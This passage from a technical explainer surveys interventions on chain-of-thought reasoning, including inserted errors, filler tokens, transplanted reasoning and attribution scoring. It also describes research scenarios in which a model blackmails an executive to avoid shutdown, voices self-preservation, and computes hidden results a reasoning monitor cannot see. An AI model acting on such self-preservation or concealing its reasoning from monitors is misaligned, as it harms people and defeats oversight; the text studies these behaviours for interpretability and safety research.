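The inserted "36" can reach the answer by two routes. In the direct route, the position that produces the answer attends to the keys and values stored at "36". In the mediated route, the model writes "72" because of "36", and the answer then depends on "72". Both routes produce the same transcript, but correcting "72" to "126" repairs the answer only if the answer depends on that step.

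### Deleting, blocking and rewriting

Changing different parts of the run can separate the routes. The table shows what to expect if only one of them is at work:

| Intervention | Answer depends on "72" | Answer depends directly on "36" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "the total is 36", keep "twice that is 72" | Stays 72 | Changes |
| Keep all the words, block attention from the answer to "36" | Stays 72 | Changes |
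| Keep "36", rewrite the next step as "twice that is 126" | Becomes 126 | Stays 72 |
| Delete "the total is 36" and let the model write the rest again | Probably becomes 126 | Probably becomes 126 |

The last intervention measures the total effect of the insertion but can't tell the routes apart.

In practice, both routes may contribute. Let $P(i, g)$ be the probability that the model answers 72 when the inserted total is $i$ and the next step gives $g$. Suppose that $P(36, 72) = 0.95$, $P(63, 72) = 0.60$, $P(36, 126) = 0.20$ and $P(63, 126) = 0.01$ (values invented for the illustration). If the model always doubles correctly, the total effect splits into a direct part and a mediated part:

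$$\underbrace{P(36,72) - P(63,72)}_{\text{direct: } 0.35} + \underbrace{P(63,72) - P(63,126)}_{\text{mediated: } 0.59} = 0.94$$

Changing the generated step before the inserted total gives a different split of the same 0.94:

$$\underbrace{P(36,72) - P(36,126)}_{\text{mediated: } 0.75} + \underbrace{P(36,126) - P(63,126)}_{\text{direct: } 0.19} = 0.94$$

The splits differ because each edit introduces a contradiction into the original reasoning. For example, "The total is 63, twice that is 72" contains a visible mistake, and the model may react to the mistake as well as to the numbers. Researchers who report the size of one route should therefore also report what they held fixed.

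### Blocking attention to a sentence

Without changing the transcript, software can set an attention head's weights for chosen positions to zero so that the head takes no information from them.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested how individual sentences affect later ones in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length. They used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult math problems, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they stopped all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions at each later sentence.

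In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first gave 20, then calculated 19 by another method, pointed out the conflict, and explained that leading zeros don't count. Blocking attention to the sentence where it proposed rechecking the 20 had a strong effect on the sentence that pointed out the conflict and on the explanation more than 50 sentences later. In the trip example, blocking "the total is 36" should have a strong effect at "72", but little effect at the answer if the model just repeats "72" there.

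Bogdan and colleagues describe the result as the direct effect of one sentence on another, but it can include indirect effects through activations. Keeping the words fixed prevents the first sentence from influencing the later one by changing what the model writes. However, a block that applies to all later tokens also changes the activations at the sentences in between, and tokens in the later sentence attend to those.

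Blocking attention only from the answer to "36" avoids this problem, but the network may already have copied the total into its activations at "twice" or at the period after "36". It can still use that copy to produce the answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the unwritten influence of "36" was unimportant. Deleting the sentence and rerunning the network removes any such copies too, because the rerun recomputes the activations at every later word.

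Bogdan and colleagues checked the blocking method against resampling, which measures a sentence's total effect by having the model write a different sentence and everything after it. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 solutions. The average correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, but correlations this low give little assurance about any single link. Bogdan and colleagues also note that blocking puts the network in a situation unlike its training. Some of the change may therefore come from the disruption itself, and blocking an irrelevant sentence of the same length would help estimate how much.

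### Filler tokens

The best evidence that a network stores intermediate results at positions with unrelated text comes from filler, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. The dots contain no information about the question, but the network still computes activations at each one, and those activations can depend on the question.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with dots, and the model's accuracy didn't rise on any of eight tasks. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that a transformer could in principle benefit from such filler. On 3SUM, a problem about finding three numbers with a given sum, a 34-million-parameter Llama model did better with filler, and the advantage grew as the problems got longer, up to length 12.

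Some large models now benefit without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open-weight models with no written reasoning. The table shows their accuracy without and with filler:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Add two recalled facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
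| Give a letter of a name the model must first recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question didn't help. This is consistent with causal attention, in which a token can't attend to later tokens, so a dot placed before the question can't hold anything computed from it.

Brauer and colleagues also traced where the information went. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position directed as much as 15.8 percent of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler, this share fell to between 3 and 4 percent, while the filler received 13 percent with 10 dots and 18 percent with 100. The filler positions also attended to the question, so an experiment that blocked only the answer position's attention to the question could miss much of the question's influence.

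The team used the logit lens to read intermediate results at the dots. When the model added two atomic numbers, the first was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

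To test whether the answer depends on this content, Brauer and colleagues replaced the cached keys and values at the dots with those from a run about a different fact. Asvin G. and Lindsey applied the same kind of patch to the user's request in their haggis experiment. In 500 pairs with 100 dots, the patch raised the other run's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. The original question was still in the context, which may be why the patch didn't succeed more often.

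For sums of two facts, patching only the 12 positions where the first number was readable with the logit lens produced 93 percent of the change in rank that came from patching all the filler. Patching the other 41 positions had little effect, so the network was using the positions that the logit lens had identified.

It makes little difference whether the dots are inserted or the model writes them. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, solved 29 percent of the equation problems without filler, 39 percent after writing 25 dots itself, and 46 percent after counting to 25.

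The effect can depend heavily on the type of filler, though. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and found that every type of filler helped on a variable-counting task, but none helped on arithmetic. On multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits reduced it from about 91 percent to almost zero. The study suggests that some fillers change the kind of response the model gives, which could affect accuracy without any hidden calculation. A change in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of computation at the filler than a patch that transfers a specific answer.

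These results also affect the design of deletion experiments. Replacing "the total is 36" with a row of dots keeps the length constant, but it may not be neutral, because the network could use the dots to work out the correct total if the question is still in the context.

### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Removing the inserted text while keeping what the model wrote in response isolates the mediated route. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues did this with hints in *Thought Branches* (2025). They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and they kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one chain of thought that reached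 the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

They then placed the first sentence of this reasoning after the same question without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The model could no longer attend to the hint and recomputed its activations at the transplanted sentences without it, so any remaining influence of the hint had to come from the words of the reasoning.

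The hinted answer became more common as Macar and colleagues transplanted more sentences. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for most of it. The team calls this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In support of this, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in reasoning written with a hint.

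The experiment shows that the words alone can lead a model to the hinted answer, but it doesn't show that the hint accounts for the whole curve. The team selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer. Reasoning that reached the same answer by chance, without a hint, would probably also make that answer more likely as more of it was transplanted. Comparing the two curves would show what the hint added. To measure the direct route, one could let the model continue from the same partial reasoning with the hint still in the prompt. Any increase in how often the model gives the hinted answer would come from the hint's continued presence.

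The transplanted reasoning is also inserted text. The model sampled it in response to one prompt and then had to continue it after a different prompt, under which some of the sentences would have been less likely. A model that reacts to this mismatch might reconsider more often than it would in the original run, which would make the experiment understate the influence of the words. Macar and colleagues found that the model didn't immediately abandon the biased reasoning, so this effect was probably limited.

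Reasoning can also strengthen an outside influence. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a user asked R1-Qwen-7B for a haiku about a quark, and the experimenters injected the concept "antibiotic". The model wrote in its reasoning that the user had "corrected themselves and said antibiotics", then produced a haiku about antibiotics. The paper argues that the model's reasoning amplifies a small initial change. The quoted reasoning makes this plausible, but the injected concept could also have influenced the haiku directly. Transplanting the reasoning into a run without the injection would test whether the reasoning alone leads to a haiku about antibiotics.

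### Does the model follow an inserted error?

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used another model to introduce a mistake into one sentence of a model's reasoning, then had the original model finish the reasoning and answer. The effect varied widely by task. Averaged over where the mistake appeared, the answer changed about half the time on algebra problems and about 7 percent of the time on easy science questions.

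One of their examples shows the mediated route. In the problem, 30 percent of a population owned a television, and 24 percent of those owners had at least four. The inserted sentence changed 24 to 20. The model then calculated 20 percent of 30 percent, got 6 percent, and found that this wasn't among the choices. It picked 4.67 percent, although the correct option, 7.2 percent, was slightly closer to its own result.

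Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a much larger version of this test on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They started from problems that each model had solved correctly, corrupted one step, cut off the reasoning there, and made the model continue in the same turn. An error counted as followed if the final answer was wrong:

| Model | GSM8K (grade-school math) | MMLU (exam questions) | BBH (harder reasoning) |
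|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed inserted errors more often on tasks they found harder. On an easy problem, a model can work out the correct result from the question, so the inserted step has little influence. Words or numbers found only in the inserted step were also more likely to reappear in continuations that ended in a wrong answer. This suggests the models were building on the error and not just failing for some other reason.

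The R1 model's low rates fit the idea that reasoning training teaches models to check their work. However, Jia and Mu altered the steps the model wrote after its thinking block. If that block was still in the context, the model may have relied on the worked solution in it.

Some of the study's numbers are uncertain. Two people who checked a random sample found that Gemma had followed the error in 24 percent of BBH cases, compared with 44 percent by the study's own labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15 and 0 percent, so the order of the tasks stayed the same but the gap between them was smaller. The study also gives little evidence about how often models ignore an error and how often they correct it, because the share of non-followed errors classed as ignored ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on the instructions given to the labeling model.

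In Jia and Mu's statistical model, task difficulty accounts for nearly all of the explained variation. But the kind of error clearly matters in some cases. On BBH's multistep arithmetic, the closest of their tasks to the trip example, Gemma followed a changed number 64.5 percent of the time. It followed an error stated in words, such as a confidently named false answer, only 18.6 percent of the time. An error seems to have more influence when the next calculation uses it.

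Earlier errors also had more influence. Gemma followed 33.5 percent of errors inserted a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5 percent of those inserted three quarters of the way through. This fits the mediated route, because an early error leaves more steps to build on it. But harder problems may also have longer reasoning, and Jia and Mu conclude that position and difficulty both contribute.

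A probe on Gemma's activations around the inserted step predicted whether the model would ignore the error. It was 79.4 percent accurate, about 12 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. On a small set of cases labeled by humans, it was only 66.7 percent accurate, against 60.6 percent for guessing. Steering along a single probe direction didn't change the model's behavior. Steering along eight directions at the strongest setting changed 14 of 57 cases from following the error to not following it. The probe had therefore found a signal that correlated with the outcome but probably wasn't its main cause.

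### Correct answers after wrong reasoning

A model's final answer may not depend on an error, even when the error spreads through the written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the thinking of three R1 models and Qwen3-4B, then let each model finish thinking and answer. They scored the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer separately.

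On GSM8K problems, the R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking but then gave the correct answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases. In one case, the thinking concluded "$20" but the model gave the correct answer, $18. The R1 models explicitly corrected the mistake in less than 6 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected the mistake in its thinking 43 percent of the time on GSM8K and 82 percent on the harder MATH500 problems.

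Phan and colleagues interpret the R1 result as a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem again when it writes the answer. To test this, they hid the question in one test and made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. In both tests, the model still sometimes gave correct answers after wrong thinking. But even with the question hidden, the model can redo a calculation if the wrong step contains the numbers it needs, as "3 + 4 = 6" does. If the wrong step is "The total is 36", a model that can't see the question could recover 63 only if earlier reasoning supplied it.

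On either explanation, the model bases its answer on tokens before the wrong conclusion. In the trip example, a model could write "twice that is 72" and still answer 126 by attending to the prices in the question. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would then mispredict the model's answer.

The models recovered much less often from their own mistakes than from inserted ones. Phan and colleagues report a rate of at most 1.9 percent, but this is a share of all problems, including those with no mistake to recover from. Among GSM8K problems where the thinking was wrong, their figures imply a recovery rate of about 5 to 11 percent, which is still far below the rate for inserted errors. But the two groups of problems aren't equivalent, since models tend to make their own mistakes on problems they can't solve, while the inserted mistakes were spread over all problems. A high recovery rate from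 inserted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a model catches its own.

### Does it matter whose turn holds the error?

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the error is "The answer is 3." The model replied that this was wrong when it was in the user's message, but ended its own turn without a correction when the error was already there.

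Tsui measured the difference with a score called the blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 60 percent of errors in the user's turn and 21 percent of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without reasoning training and was small or negative for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, recovered from 92 percent of math errors in its own turn and 89 percent of those in the user's.

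The score doesn't show that models trust a sentence more because they take it for their own, since the design can't separate the role label from the position in the turn, as Tsui acknowledges. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and has a natural opportunity to disagree, whereas after an error in its own turn, the most likely continuation may be to stop. Putting the error in an earlier assistant turn, followed by a neutral user message such as "Please continue", would help separate the effect of the role label from that of position.

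An intervention on activations gives some evidence that the network represents the difference internally. Tsui averaged the activations at the last token of the error in each condition and took the difference between the two averages. Shifting activations along this direction, from the "own turn" average toward the "user's turn" average, made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more errors in their own turns, while random shifts generally had little effect at moderate strengths. The direction also worked on other datasets, but it has the same confound as the score.

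Tsui got a larger effect by appending "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 12 to 87 percent correct, about the same as with thinking on. "Wait" is also inserted text, and it probably works mainly by the mediated route, since it makes the model write a check that the answer can use. It barely moved the activations along the direction between the two turns, so it doesn't seem to work by making the error look like the user's.

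Reasoning models gain less from an added "Wait", probably because they already reconsider without it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), appending "Wait" after an early intervention on logic problems improved recovery by 0.3 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary training conversations almost never contain words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. But training a model to recover from inserted errors may not teach it to correct its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that such training was not enough, even when the inserted errors covered the mistakes the model would plausibly make.

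Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models may not have known the right answer for the rest, in which case moving the error to the user's message couldn't help.

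## How much of the outcome is due to the inserted text?

An email assistant is again deciding whether to blackmail an executive over his affair to avoid being shut down. Partway through its reasoning, an experimenter inserts "But I'm not sure about this", lets the model continue many times, and counts how often it resorts to blackmail. The experimenter then does the same with a neutral sentence, and with no insertion at all. With invented numbers, the results might be:

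| Next sentence in the reasoning | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Whatever the model writes | 40% |
| Inserted: "The inbox has eleven emails" | 46% |
| Inserted: "But I'm not sure about this" | 34% |

Inserting doubt lowers the blackmail rate by 6 points compared with inserting nothing, and by 12 points compared with inserting a neutral sentence. The 6-point difference measures what an attacker's edit did to a run, including any effect of interrupting the reasoning with an outside sentence. The 12-point difference is better for judging whether doubt deters blackmail, because the reasoning is interrupted in both cases.

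A third comparison uses what the model writes when nothing is inserted, which sometimes also expresses doubt. Suppose 20 percent of its continuations express doubt, and 24 percent of these end in blackmail, against 44 percent of the others. The overall rate is then 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 44 = 40 percent, as in the table. The blackmail rate after the model's own doubts is 20 points lower than after its other sentences, while the rate after the inserted doubt is only 10 points lower than after those other sentences.

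Differences of this size take many samples to measure. The standard error of the 6-point difference is about 7 points with 100 continuations per condition and about 2 points with 1,000.

### Inserted and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on a blackmail scenario from earlier research at Anthropic and on a similar one about whistleblowing. They tried to deter the behavior by inserting sentences that raised doubts, ethical concerns, consequences, questions or alternatives, or called for a pause. These sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For comparison, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning. They call these resampled sentences on-policy and the other three kinds off-policy.

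The off-policy sentences barely changed the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behavior. The team had chosen the five positions in each chain of thought where changing the sentence mattered most, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

They also looked at what happened immediately after each sentence. A rubric compared the 128 characters before it with the 128 after it:

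| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: acknowledged only | Blackmail: plan shifted | Whistleblowing: plan shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten and resampled sentences shifted the plan at nearly the same rate, 64.7 and 67.4 percent. Macar and colleagues say that models often ignore off-policy sentences, such as the handwritten ones, or quickly overwrite them. The model ignored the handwritten sentences more often than the resampled ones, but only about a quarter of the time, so this can't explain why the handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the outcome.

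The model may have changed its plan and later returned to it. Or the plan may have changed in a direction that didn't reduce blackmail, since the rubric doesn't record direction. In one example, the model was thinking about the executive's passcode when the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" appeared. It then considered telling others about the affair, which counts as a plan shift but moves toward the harmful behavior.

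The local labels are also noisy. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" appears after the same line of reasoning in two of the paper's examples. The model ignored the sentence in one example and changed its plan in the other.

The local pattern was different for math problems. Handwritten sentences shifted the model's approach 64.7 percent of the time, and resampled ones did so 55.1 percent of the time. The model ignored 9.2 percent of the handwritten sentences and 32.3 percent of the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. So whatever weakens insertions in the blackmail scenario may not weaken them in every task.

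### Sentences that come back

Removing a sentence may have little effect because the model writes the same thing again a few lines later. To measure this, Macar and colleagues resample from the sentence's position and compare embeddings to look for a sentence with a similar meaning in the new text. If they find one, they resample again from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes until no similar sentence appears.

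They then define two measures of importance. Let $A$ be the final outcome, in six categories from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, $S_i$ the original sentence, and $T_j$ the sentence at position $j$ in a new continuation:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

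The first compares outcomes when the model keeps the sentence with outcomes when it writes something different at that point. The second uses only continuations in which nothing similar to the sentence appears later either.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important on the first measure, but sentences that stated a plan stood out on the second. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the second measure. If two outcomes are equally likely, a score of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about 4 percentage points. Self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience, disappearing after one to four rounds. They take this as evidence that such statements rationalize the decision rather than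 drive it.

The result for plans is less informative than the result for self-preservation. A model that never writes anything like "email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair" will rarely blackmail him, whatever led it to the idea. Excluding every later version of the plan therefore comes close to excluding the blackmail itself, so plans are almost guaranteed a high score. When statements about survival are excluded, the model can still blackmail for other reasons, and it did so at nearly the same rate. But a goal could influence the model through its activations without appearing in the text, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would miss this.

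### Is there a hidden confounder?

Resampling may look weaker than insertion because the experimenter only selects among sentences the model wrote. This would be a serious problem in a study of people, because someone who voices doubt about a plan was probably hesitant already, and that hesitation may affect their decision whether or not they voice it. Randomly assigning people to say "I'm not sure" would remove this confounder.

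For a language model, the same worry doesn't apply if the preceding text is fixed. The argument has four steps:

1. Given the preceding tokens $c$ and fixed weights, the network assigns a definite probability to every possible next sentence $s$.
2. The software chooses $s$ with random numbers that have no other influence on what follows.
3. For the reasons given in the first section, what the network computes afterward doesn't depend on how $s$ got there.
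4. For the same $c$ and $s$, a sampled sentence and an inserted one therefore lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

The activations before the sentence depend only on $c$, which is the same in every continuation. Any hesitation in them is therefore the same whether the model goes on to write "I'm not sure" or something else.

If the wording is identical, the two methods can't give different results. They can differ only in which wordings they average over. Write $P(Y \mid c, s)$ for the probability of outcome $Y$ after sentence $s$. For an intended meaning $m$, such as doubt, the two methods estimate

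$$\text{resampling: } \sum_s q(s \mid c, m)\,P(Y \mid c, s), \qquad \text{insertion: } \sum_s r(s)\,P(Y \mid c, s)$$

where $q$ is the model's own distribution over sentences with that meaning and $r$ is the experimenter's.

Suppose "But I'm not sure about this" leads to blackmail 34 percent of the time, and "I'm not sure, since threatening Kyle would be wrong" leads to it 14 percent. If the model's own doubts are split evenly between the two wordings, resampling gives a blackmail rate of 24 percent, while inserting only the first wording gives 34 percent. The results differ by 10 points even though each sentence has the same effect under both methods.

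The argument holds only if the inserted sentence has the same token IDs as the sampled one, the experimenter selects sentences by their own content and not by what follows them, and the comparison uses the same positions. Positions matter because a model might never express an ethical concern at some points in its reasoning. Resampling then supplies no sentence there, but an experimenter can still insert one. If concerns have less effect at those points, insertion will look weaker for that reason alone. Pasting each resampled sentence back after the same text tests the setup, because any difference beyond chance and rounding would reveal a mistake.

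### Wording, fit or foreignness?

The argument narrows the cause to properties of the sentences, but leaves at least three possible explanations. The model's own sentences may contain more specific content. They may also fit the preceding reasoning better, so that a phrase like "this approach" refers to something in it. Or the network may give an inserted sentence less weight because it is improbable.

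Macar and colleagues favor an explanation that combines the last two, in which unfamiliar text triggers error correction. One of their own tests is evidence against improbability as the main cause. They gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it construct sentences, and these still worked less well than resampled ones. They conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability. But sentences of equal probability can differ in content, so the test doesn't show that matching the distribution is what matters.

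Style doesn't seem to be the explanation either. Sentences the same model had written in other contexts were about as ineffective as handwritten ones. The math results also suggest this, since a general tendency to discount foreign text should have weakened handwritten sentences there too. Explicit detection probably doesn't explain much, because models rarely remark on inserted text and can resist it without flagging it. Content and fit are more plausible explanations, but these experiments don't separate them.

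Crossing content with plausibility would help. At each position, an experimenter would collect sentences the model writes itself, some doubtful and some not, then paraphrase each one so that its meaning stays the same but its probability falls sharply. Independent raters would check the meanings. Inserting all four kinds might give these invented results:

| | No doubt expressed | Doubt expressed | Difference |
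|---|---|---|---|
| Likely wording | 44% | 24% | −20 points |
| Unlikely wording | 46% | 34% | −12 points |

Here doubt reduces blackmail under both wordings, but by 8 points less when the wording is unlikely. If the experimenter had compared both wordings with the uninterrupted rate of 40 percent, the reduction would have been 16 points for the likely wording and 6 for the unlikely one. The likely wording would then have seemed nearly three times as effective, although it is less than twice as effective in the like-for-like comparison. Some of the gap between resampling and insertion could therefore come from the choice of baseline.

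The unlikely sentences could include some that refer correctly to the current plan but use rare synonyms. This would help separate the effect of fitting the plan from the effect of being improbable. If these sentences worked as well as the originals, improbability alone wouldn't matter much. If they failed, the network's response to surprising words would explain the results better than fit would.

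### Replacing all of the reasoning

Some experiments replace a whole chain of thought, which changes more than its content. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* with a driving model that reasons about a camera image from an underground garage and then gives a direction. For every image, they replaced the model's reasoning with the same text, which described a right-turn exit sign and concluded "turn right". The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, fell from 72.14 to 11.84 percent. In a second test, they kept the model's own reasoning for each image and swapped only the direction words, such as "left" and "right", and the score fell to 16.80 percent.

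Lin and colleagues attribute any change in the decision to the content of the reasoning, because the image, the instruction and the weights stayed the same. Holding these constant rules out confounding, so the replacement caused the drop. But the replacement changed several things at once, namely the conclusion, the description of the scene, how well that description matched the image, and the probability of the text. Although the fixed reasoning came from the model's own outputs, it was off-policy for nearly every image it accompanied.

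Swapping the direction words is a better test because it leaves most of the description intact. It shows that a few words account for most of the drop. Simple copying could also explain this result, because the swapped words are exactly the ones a copying model would repeat. The test therefore doesn't support Lin and colleagues' claim that copying is ruled out and the model must be following the conclusion of the reasoning. A stronger test would reverse the analysis of the signs and remove the concluding sentence, so that the answer no longer appeared in the reasoning.

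The reasoning's influence also depended on the task. When the model had to produce a path toward a target, the fixed reasoning raised its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 meters.

Lin and colleagues also measure how much more probable the correct decision is with the original reasoning than with padding tokens of the same length. The average difference in log probability was 1.81 for directions, which makes the decision about six times as probable, and 0.09 for paths. A block of padding where reasoning should be is itself a strange input, so the 1.81 includes whatever the padding does to the model and doesn't isolate the contribution of meaning, as they say it does. Fluent reasoning of the same length about something irrelevant to the turn would be a more neutral comparison. The paper's introduction mentions controls of this kind, but its results compare replaced reasoning only with the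 model's normal reasoning.

### Passing credit through generated steps

The experiments described so far test one passage at a time, while context attribution methods try to score every part of the context. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random sets of sentences from the context and measures how probable the model's original response is without them. It then fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which sentences are present, and uses each sentence's weight as its score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so a small number of trials can be enough. One example needed 32 trials for a context of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that this approach works well on some models but gives very inaccurate scores on others. It also points out that a document may support a claim without influencing the model, which would have made the claim anyway.

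When a model reasons before it answers, the scores also have to cover the mediated route. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, deal with this by scoring the influence of every earlier part of the text on each generated part, then passing credit backward. For the trip example, with its inserted "the total is 36", suppose the scores are as follows:

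| Influenced text | From "the total is 36" | From "twice that is 72" | From the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "twice that is 72" | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |
| Answer: 72 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The inserted total contributes 0.2 directly and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 through the generated step, or 0.8 altogether. The question contributes the remaining 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, also through the generated step. A method that counted only direct influence would have assigned 0.2 to the inserted total and 0 to the question.

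For longer reasoning, let $A$ be the matrix of direct scores. Adding the paths of every length gives

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum is finite because influence only runs forward in the text. Walker and Ewetz pass credit back until it reaches the prompt, which makes sense when the model wrote everything after the prompt. But if an experimenter inserted one of the steps, the prompt didn't cause that step, so the credit should stop there. Software that treats the whole reasoning as generated would wrongly credit the prompt for the experimenter's words.

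Walker and Ewetz compared their method with direct-only attribution on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measured how quickly the original response became improbable. Their method, which passes credit through the steps, gave better rankings in every comparison reported in the main text, with an average improvement of 11 percent in one set of tests and 16 percent in another.

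Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, found a similar benefit in models that reason about images. In one example, an officer's cap was important evidence for the answer. Out of 176 parts of the image, it ranked 164th by direct influence, 51st along the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all paths. Much of its influence was spread over many weak links, which any method that keeps only the strongest links would discard.

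These scores depend on strong assumptions. Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero and make the rest add up to one, because negative values made the propagation unstable. The inserted doubt could therefore never receive a negative score, even though it lowered blackmail by 6 or 12 points. They also assume that influence combines linearly. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not a picture of the network's internal computation.

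*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by its effect on the log probability of a response. The method runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original context and once with the chosen tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens, then traces the difference in log probability back through each operation in the network. The scores add up exactly to that difference, and a negative score means that the token made the response less likely. On Qwen3-8B, the method did best on 10 of 13 tasks in one of the paper's deletion tests.

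All of these methods score a fixed response rather than measure how often an outcome occurs. If the model writes "As the professor says, the answer is B", removing the professor's hint makes that sentence much less probable, even if the model would still have answered B in other words. Liang and colleagues, like Walker and Ewetz, check their scores with deletion tests that replace text with end-of-sequence tokens. Good results show that the scores predict the effect of this unnatural replacement, but not necessarily the effect of replacing a sentence with another the model might have written.

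### Why the shares are not unique

Even with perfect measurements, two causes that interact have no single correct share each. Suppose a context contains two inserted sentences, A and B, and the blackmail rate depends on them in one of three ways (again with invented numbers):

| Case | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Effect of removing one from both | Equal-split share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
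| Independent | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Redundant: either is enough | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Synergistic: both are needed | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 20 points |

In the redundant case, removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out scoring gives both zero credit for a 40-point effect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure when each agent in a team has an identical copy. In the synergistic case, leave-one-out scoring gives each sentence the full 40 points, and the shares add up to twice the actual effect.

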